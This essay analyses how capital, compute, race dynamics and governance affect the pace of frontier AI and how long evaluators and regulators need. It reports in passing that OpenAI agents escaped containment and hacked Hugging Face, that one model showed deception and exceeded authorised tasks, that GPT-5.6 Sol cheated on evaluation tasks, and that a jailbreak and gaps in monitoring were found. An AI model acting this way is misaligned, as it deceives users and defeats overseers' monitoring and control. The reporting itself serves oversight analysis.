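| Train a skilled researcher | Years | Hire from rivals |

The entries for the grid, chips, memory and researchers are rough orders of magnitude that vary a lot by place and supplier. The other entries have better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery. By the end of the year, it had cut that to weeks.

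Money that a developer raises today for a new gigawatt site will do little for its models before 2029. Until then, the developer can only use the money to compete for capacity that is already built or under construction, and that capacity can arrive late even when the customer has the cash, as Microsoft found this year. A funding round therefore affects development partly at once, through renting, and partly years later, through new sites.

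Each step of a training run starts from the results of the step before, so developers can't run the steps at the same time. More chips can make each step larger or faster, but only up to a point. Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to reach nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length a run is probably not worth continuing, since a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms could finish with a better model. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers use still more chips.

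Research skill is scarce in a different way, because money moves researchers between companies much faster than it produces new ones. Turing Post reports that John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at Google DeepMind, left for Anthropic with two colleagues, and that Noam Shazeer, whom Google had brought in through a $2 billion deal, left for OpenAI. Such moves may speed up the company that hires, but they slow down the one that loses its people, so they advance the frontier as a whole much less than one would expect from the salaries.

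### When AI does the research

Extra chips speed up research only to the extent that a lack of chips is slowing it down. They help much less if research is short of people with good ideas.

A common model measures the returns to research with a number r, where doubling all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If AI systems do the research, better software means more or better researchers, who improve the software again. This progress accelerates without any new chips if r is above 1 and fizzles out if r is below 1. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

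Epoch AI finds two errors in those estimates. Many of the estimates assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year, which is probably too slow, and a faster rate would raise r. They also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting this would lower r. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of compute makes runaway acceleration less likely but does not rule it out.

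Even with plenty of chips, research may be hard to divide among AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the need to divide, coordinate and recombine the work of millions of virtual researchers could cap their progress. Chan and colleagues also point to the difficulty of fitting AI into existing research, but still think some speed-up is plausible. They warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

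The more research labour AI does, the larger the share of the remaining delay that money can remove. In an invented example, a research project takes ten weeks, with four spent on thinking and coding and six on waiting for experiments to run. Doubling the compute cuts the waiting to three weeks and the project to seven, so research goes 1.4 times as fast. If AI first makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks. Doubling the compute then cuts it to 3.4 weeks, so research goes 1.9 times as fast as it did before the doubling.

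AI systems running on chips would also start to do the research. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, illustrates the scale. If 1,000 copies of a human-level AI run today and the number grows tenfold a year, 100 million will run after five years. A developer with enough capital would no longer need to recruit from the small pool of skilled researchers. *From AGI to ASI* also lists obstacles, which the blog sensemaker considers the most useful part of the paper. They include limited data, demand for chips and energy, and the chance that research gets harder.

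OpenAI shows early signs of automation. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had been doubling roughly every month. In the company's Codex project, the share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. These numbers are good evidence that researchers use AI heavily and write more code with it, but making a model more capable takes more than code.

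### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind has published conflicting evidence on whether AI already speeds up its research. Google released the safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) with a new model in October. That month, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its progress from AI. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

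On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next ones. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs on its own.

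Both accounts could be true. If AI halves the work needed for each improvement while improvements become twice as hard to find, AI is a major factor in progress, but the pace does not change. The faster launch schedule is weak evidence either way. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can release more variants without advancing the frontier any faster.

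On the pace of progress, the October account is the better evidence, because it rests on a measured index and Kavukcuoglu's remark was a general one in an interview. Google also has a financial interest in the more exciting story. In August, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's capital spending, as 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon admitted that AI revenue did not yet support that spending and that today's technology was far from full self-improvement, but expected it to arrive, most likely, within the next few years. (A developer may have the opposite incentive in a safety report, where evidence of acceleration could invite tighter controls.)

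The October finding supports the view that money speeds up development, since DeepMind credited compute and investment for the one model that beat its trend. But this is a company's explanation of a single result, and nobody has tested it by building Argon on a smaller budget.

### Followers on a tenth of the compute

If capital determines the pace of AI progress, developers with much less of it should be far behind. Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good test of this. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

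Yet the gap in capability is a matter of months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a comparison in May 2026 found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate in October 2025 was about three months. The gap is wider on cybersecurity tasks, where the leading open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* compares Chinese and US models directly, and its seven-month figure is an average since 2023.

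These gaps change over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, then other companies work out what it did and catch up. The lead just after a breakthrough could therefore be much longer than the four-month average.

The formula roughly predicts that a tenfold difference in budget will produce a lag of ten months if g is 16, and seven months if g is 52. The observed lags of four to seven months are mostly shorter. If g is 16, the formula would predict lags that short for followers with between a fifth and two-fifths of the leaders' compute, but the followers have only about a tenth.

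Copying probably explains much of the difference. Followers can reproduce a published idea without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, against 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the method has limits. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold difference in compute, but not for the whole tenfold gap.

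This is only partly evidence against the claim that capital speeds up AI. It shows that a tenfold budget advantage gives a developer a lead of months, and that a developer can get close to the frontier with far less money than Anthropic has raised. But the followers are quick partly because they can copy work the leaders paid for. If the leaders' budgets shrank, the followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Leaders could also slow them by keeping their best models private or selling them only to selected customers.

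For many uses, a model some months behind is good enough. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That ranking probably overstates their share of all AI use, since most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Even so, spending at the frontier creates a second deadline for regulators, which is when open-weight developers match the new capability. If regulators need 12 months to respond and open-weight developers match it within four to seven months, people will already be running copies that no developer can withdraw.

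## Why large commitments make delay costly, and when they do not

A developer that can afford to build quickly may also be able to afford a delay. Suppose a company owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute and has just finished a model, and outside testers ask for two more weeks before anyone uses it. It owes most of that money whether or not it agrees, so the size of the bill is a poor guide to the cost of waiting.

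### What a two-week wait costs

A developer that buys $50 billion of hardware and writes it off evenly over five years records $10 billion of depreciation a year, or about $27 million a day and about $384 million over two weeks. If it borrowed the whole sum at 5.75%, the rate on the largest part of the debt behind Anthropic's chips, it also owes $7.9 million a day in interest, or $110 million over two weeks.

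Together, interest and the aging of the chips cost almost half a billion dollars, but the developer bears these costs whether it waits or not. They are sunk, meaning that no decision today can change them, so a rational firm ignores them. The cost of waiting is only the difference between what the hardware would have earned and what it earns instead.

If the hardware stood idle, the developer would lose 14 days out of a five-year working life, and $384 million would be a fair first guess at the loss. But the testers asked for a wait on one model, and the chips can do other work in the meantime. They can serve customers with the previous model or run safety research. In an invented example, the hardware would have produced $27 million a day of value in its planned use and earns $20 million a day serving customers. The wait then costs $7 million a day, or $98 million in total. The developer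 could also rent the chips out, as SpaceX does, at prices that rose about 30% in early 2026. (If the tenant is a rival, one developer's restraint may then speed up another.)

The developer also sells its new model two weeks later, and how much that matters depends on the competition. Followers who copy a model mostly can't start until it is released, so the delay holds them back too. But a rival training its own model keeps going, and each day of delay shrinks the developer's lead over that rival. This loss doesn't appear in any depreciation schedule, and it can be much larger than the cost of the hardware.

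### When the fixed bills matter

A developer can ignore sunk costs when deciding whether to delay a model only while it can pay them. Suppose a company has fixed bills of $1 billion a month and revenue of $800 million a month, and expects its next model to raise monthly revenue to $1.2 billion. With $400 million in the bank, it runs out of money in two months, so it can't delay the model by three. With $6 billion and the same bills, it could wait two and a half years.

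Companies that depend on new loans are closest to the first case. International Business Times' *Companies Are Spending Billions To Build Data Centers* (2026) describes two of them, CoreWeave and Applied Digital, whose capital spending far exceeds the cash from their operations. Borrowing has also become harder. Parekh reports that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. A data centre company in that position needs its customers to start paying on time. But if the contract requires a developer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, the developer can postpone a training run without hurting its supplier.

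Anthropic is much closer to the second case. Its September reserves and November share sales total about $264 billion, more than three times the compute and infrastructure bills due within a year. Even if a two-week wait wiped out all revenue for that period, Anthropic would lose about $2.6 billion at the third-quarter rate, or 1% of the $264 billion. Abundant capital makes waiting easier to afford for a company like this.

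The main objection is that investors supplied the money because they expect fast growth. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 are larger than its reserves, so it may need investors again. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, the company would have to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same sum, and the existing owners would bear the loss. So Anthropic can easily afford a short delay, but one long enough to change what investors expect could be expensive.

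Large, irreversible costs normally give a company a reason to wait before spending the money, because it can learn more first and avoid a mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the AI race as an exception, in which developers undervalue the option to wait because they fear coming second.

### Racing for a prize

Several economic models describe how that fear affects safety. In the simplest, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at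 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s·e/μ = 1/n, so that s = μ/(e·n),

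up to the maximum of 1. If the teams do know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the team in second place, so it takes more risk the closer that team is. The table applies the formulas for both cases with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
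| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model does not include money, but cheaper capital would plausibly change all three inputs. More teams could afford to enter, which raises n. If everyone can buy the same chips, the differences in capability shrink, which lowers μ. Large fixed bills probably raise e, since a company that has to pay them loses more when a rival takes the market. All three changes increase the risk. If only one team gets the money, the risk can fall instead, because a team with a big lead has less reason to cut corners. Shareholdings between rivals should also reduce the risk. For example, Google owns part of Anthropic, so it loses less if Anthropic wins.

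The percentages illustrate a formula and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety subtracts directly from a team's score, so no team can use extra money to increase both.

### When compute gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, drop that assumption. Each developer in their model buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

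p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the two amounts of compute, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute. The important quantity is θ, the "safety tax", which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its capability grows. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are s, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

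With identical developers, cheaper compute makes the world less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and a developer quadruples both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 (a 90% chance) to about 6.4 (86%). If θ is 0.5, they rise to 12.7 (93%). The developer buys four times as much safety research in both cases, but when θ is 1.5, that isn't enough to offset the added risk from a more capable system.

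Cheaper capital has much the same effect as cheaper compute here, because borrowing costs are part of what a developer pays for its chips. The effect of abundant capital therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured well for frontier AI.

The results also depend on who gets the money. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can do harm, because it may speed up the race without ending it. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often reduces safety overall, while subsidising a much more worried one usually helps. Anyone who invests in a careful developer in the hope of making AI safer therefore has to know how much more careful it is than its rivals.

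### Whether rivals can restrain each other

Both of these models describe a single decision. Real developers compete repeatedly, so each can slow down on the understanding that the other will too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up, even without a government requiring it to. At risk levels in between, either racing or pausing can sustain itself.

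In this model, cheap capital can encourage restraint by lowering the discount rate. The firms then care more about distant profits, so a disaster would destroy more of what they value, which makes pacing easier to sustain. But if the money also speeds up development without speeding up safety research, it pushes the firms back toward racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, while Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing each other's capabilities raises the danger. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues model a single contest, in which a team that learns a rival is close is more tempted to cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh model a repeated contest, in which firms that know each other's capabilities can notice when one breaks an understanding and respond before its lead gets too big. The repeated model seems to fit frontier developers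 better, since they release models every few months.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the financial cost of time with the incentive to win the prize. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if three labs race, and 69 months if they are all held to a shared limit on research compute. The 18 months is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that speed. The model therefore can't prove that labs race, but it can show what would have to drive them if they do.

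At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The hazard over the whole period is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A lab that forgoes this reduction must gain something by moving sooner. The time value of money, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, explains little of this. Each of three labs counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so the time value of money weighs three times as much against it, but the resulting 0.75% is still less than a tenth of 8.3%. The prize for arriving first has to account for the rest. Even if a financing squeeze quadrupled the discount rate, discounting would account for only 3 of the 8.3 points.

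If Gan's numbers are roughly right, developers hurry mainly because of competition with each other, and only slightly because of the cost of capital. But the model leaves out debt and customer revenue, so it doesn't cover a company that is about to run out of cash.

It does show that a developer can slow down without idling its chips. A lab that cuts research from 50% of its compute to 25% reaches the same point after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because its total compute keeps growing. The lab could use the freed quarter of its compute to serve customers. But one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all labs, since its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

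People in a laboratory behave somewhat like this too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and whoever fell behind turned to the unsafe option. These were individuals playing a game, so the result may not apply to a company's board, which has lawyers, lenders and much longer to think.

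### Amodei's call to slow down, and the replies

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The escape of OpenAI's agents had also persuaded him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

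In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only one step unilaterally, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among developers, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He wrote that coordination would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A developer in the race that Gan describes would want this, since each company would lose far less under a common rule than by slowing down alone.

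Within hours, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman promised to give evaluators the same access. It is easy for developers to agree to slow down while none of them has to do it first.

David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers and was the White House AI adviser until March, wrote that if the companies didn't want superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He argued that they didn't need an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them form a cartel, or a government approval process, because product liability and market pressure already discipline them. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers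 to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic".

Sacks is right that no law forces Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model on schedule, and each can slow down for business reasons. Antitrust law is also meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less. But he assumes that each company's own reasons to slow down are strong enough, and the race models give reason to doubt that. A developer that bears a third of the harm from a disaster will take more risk than one that bears all of it. Liability makes the developer bear more of the harm, but only up to what it could pay.

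*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, offers a more cynical explanation. Albergotti suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may be a poor sales pitch, so a company could have good commercial reasons to want a slower race, and might even profit from slowing down. This explanation fits a developer that hasn't yet signed for its next data centres better than it fits Anthropic, which saves little by postponing a training run because contracts largely fix its compute bill for years. A slowdown that also bound its rivals could still be good for Anthropic's business, and nothing in Amodei's proposals rules that motive out.

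### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 six weeks after the September essay. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace frontier development alone. It would accept evaluators, but the other measures had to apply across the industry. He also found that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. He thought the company played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors.

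Lawyers fill a prospectus with everything that could go wrong, so a warning about competition is partly routine. But investors can sue over misleading statements, so a company has good reason to mean what it says about its plans. The filing is decent evidence that Anthropic saw falling behind as a serious commercial danger in October, but it was a less reliable guide to what the company would do in November.

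### The delays of autumn 2026

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down in several ways without waiting for its rivals. In September, OpenAI had already dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

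| Delay | Length | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Sell its other models |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Serve customers and do other research |
| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research | 14 days | Use older models, and use the new one for safety and security |
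| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Until its safeguards against misuse improve | Sell the models already on the market |

The 14-day wait is the cheapest of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included a speed limit on AI that improves AI among five principles for legislation, and suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Investors may well have contributed, but the race models predict the same gap between the two periods without them, because a company can accept a long wait without falling behind if the law binds everyone, but not if it waits alone.

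The loss from waiting is fairly small, because researchers can still use the previous model. If a new model makes research m times as fast as the old one did, a wait of D days loses D × (1 − 1/m) days of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if the newest model alone doubled the pace, a 14-day wait would lose seven days of progress, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lose 30 to 45. Most of the speed-up METR measured presumably came from earlier models, so the real loss is probably smaller. Amodei defends the shorter wait by arguing that it at least stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one.

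A six-week delay is more serious. Even if $50 billion of hardware sat idle throughout, the wasted depreciation would be about $1.15 billion, less than half a percent of the money Anthropic had available. But according to Parekh, Amodei points out that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including some of the senior people who build its models.

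These delays count against the strong version of the claim that companies with enormous financial commitments can't wait. OpenAI's commitments were once about 70 times its yearly revenue, and it still shelved a finished model. But shelving this one may have been good business, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had a replacement within weeks. Anthropic's delays are better evidence of restraint because Amodei says that no safety incident prompted them. But they are new, and he calls them experiments, which the company could end if they start to hurt its business.

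Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's larger strategy of a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the strategy works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example gets rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and he considers the "top" Anthropic is aiming for woefully inadequate. He thinks a six-week delay does little to offset years of speeding up the race.

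### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay. They were up roughly 7% at the opening and about 8%, at $98.85, a little later, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise suggests that investors do not always punish delay.

But one day's trading proves very little. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, and that the company published research on a type of cryptography on the same Monday. Traders may have been reacting to that. The shares were also volatile before Amodei published anything. An 8% rise to $98.85 implies a previous price of about $91.50. The shares had dipped below $83 the week before, so they had already gained at least 10% with no news of a delay.

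Even if the delay did cause a rise, there could be several explanations. Investors might value caution, expect a law that slows Anthropic's rivals, or be relieved that the delay was only six weeks. A better test would compare many such announcements, subtract the movement of the market, and include some delays long enough to cost real sales, but there aren't enough cases yet.

### Who can protect a delay, or end it

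If investors wanted Anthropic to hurry, they would have trouble making it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares with widely differing voting rights.

| Holder | Formal power | Bearing on a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Founders (Class F) | 50.1% of votes on general matters | Can outvote investors who want more speed |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Generally elects and removes a majority of the board | Can choose directors who support a delay, or who oppose one |
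| Employees (Class E) | Votes on certain limited matters | Can overrule the trust together with the founders, according to Mowshowitz |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | One vote per share | Can object or sell |
| Mainly suppliers and partners (Class N) | No vote, except where the law requires one | Have to rely on their contracts |

Anthropic's legal form also gives a delay some protection. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The board can therefore give up profit for safety and openly defend doing so. Directors of an ordinary company also have wide discretion, because American courts rarely second-guess business decisions made in good faith, but they would normally have to justify a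 delay as eventually good for shareholders.

The duty to balance doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not the people a dangerous model might harm. To sue, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth.

On paper, OpenAI's rules are stricter than Anthropic's, which let directors weigh money against safety. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release.

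Lenders and suppliers have power that doesn't depend on votes. They can't order a developer to train a model, but they can insist on payment, and a developer short of cash has to take their demands seriously. As long as Anthropic has plenty of cash, the founders who began its delay are the people best placed to end it. The trust could resist them by changing the board, unless the founders and employees together overruled it. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would do much to defend safety, because he sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

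## How long evaluators and regulators need

Anthropic's six-week delay helps only if overseers can use the time well. They have to notice a new capability, test it, decide what to do about it and enforce the decision. Money can speed up the first two steps, because evaluators can hire staff, buy compute and run tests in parallel. It speeds up the last two much less, because they depend more on legal authority.

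### Noticing

OpenAI's staff took about two months, from May to July 2026, to recognise the significance of the incident with its agents. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated 21 July.

During those two months, the outside evaluator METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. It published its results on 26 June (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR access to the model and told it about some internal incidents, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught them. METR also warned that without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, nobody could check whether models were learning to evade the monitoring, and this warning held up better than the reassurance.

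A bigger budget would not have given METR that access. METR got more access later in the summer, when its researchers and others from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. In October, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It could surely have afforded to do so earlier, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the gap.

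### What testers have to spend

Four bodies do much of the outside testing and supervision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government testers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. METR, which also tests models, is funded by donations. The figures below are approximate and date from 2024 and 2025, so some of these bodies have probably grown since.

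| Body | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66m a year | Over 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI | $10m a year | A few dozen at most |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m to set it up | Over 125 |
| METR | $17m from one large grant in 2024, for several years | About 30 |

Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $17.6 billion, or $191 million a day. AISI's yearly budget, about $88 million, would have covered 11 hours of those costs, and CAISI's would have covered about 75 minutes.

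This comparison overstates the testers' disadvantage, because testing a model costs far less than building one and serving it to millions of people. But tests have become more expensive. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it had spent $2,767 running seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, compared with $109 for the same tests on GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length. Testing can also take more expert time, sometimes because safeguards have improved. AISI reported in late 2025 that its experts needed ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

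Harder tests also take longer to prepare. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
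|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

To measure a horizon of 270 hours properly, METR would need tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. If three experts attempted each of 20 such tasks at $100 an hour, they would cost $1.62 million, which Anthropic spends in about 12 minutes. METR could raise that much, but even with all 60 experts working at once, the job would take longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. Money shortens this step mainly if somebody provides it before the model exists.

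### The weeks before release

Outside testers have had anything from a week to several months with a model before the public gets it.

| Model and release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Several outside groups | Up to about six months |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About a week, with an earlier version |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |

The GPT-4 figure comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, in which one tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. If that is typical, a three-week test would miss them. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR complained of having less time with o3 than with earlier models, and that it expected more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It also told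 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch.

More testing time doesn't help if testers have the wrong version. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on AISI's findings.

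The period before release may also be the wrong one to measure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before launch, while a company's own staff may use a model long before that. It argues that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

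Assessing a company's practices as well as its models takes longer still. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined the models Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. The report came out on 19 May, 92 days after the first of those dates. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic had built the more capable Mythos. These are examples of review debt, in which a developer moves on before the outside check of its previous generation of models is public.

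### Five years to an enforceable law

Deciding and enforcing took the European Union much longer than any test.

| Date | Step in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on its terms |
| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
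| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |

The EU AI Act took five years, three months and 12 days to go from proposal to enforcement. That somewhat overstates the delay for frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives three years and eight months. The last two years were a planned transition after the law was in force, during which the AI Office hired staff and companies prepared to comply. More money might have shortened the transition, but it would not have sped up the negotiations between 27 governments and the European Parliament.

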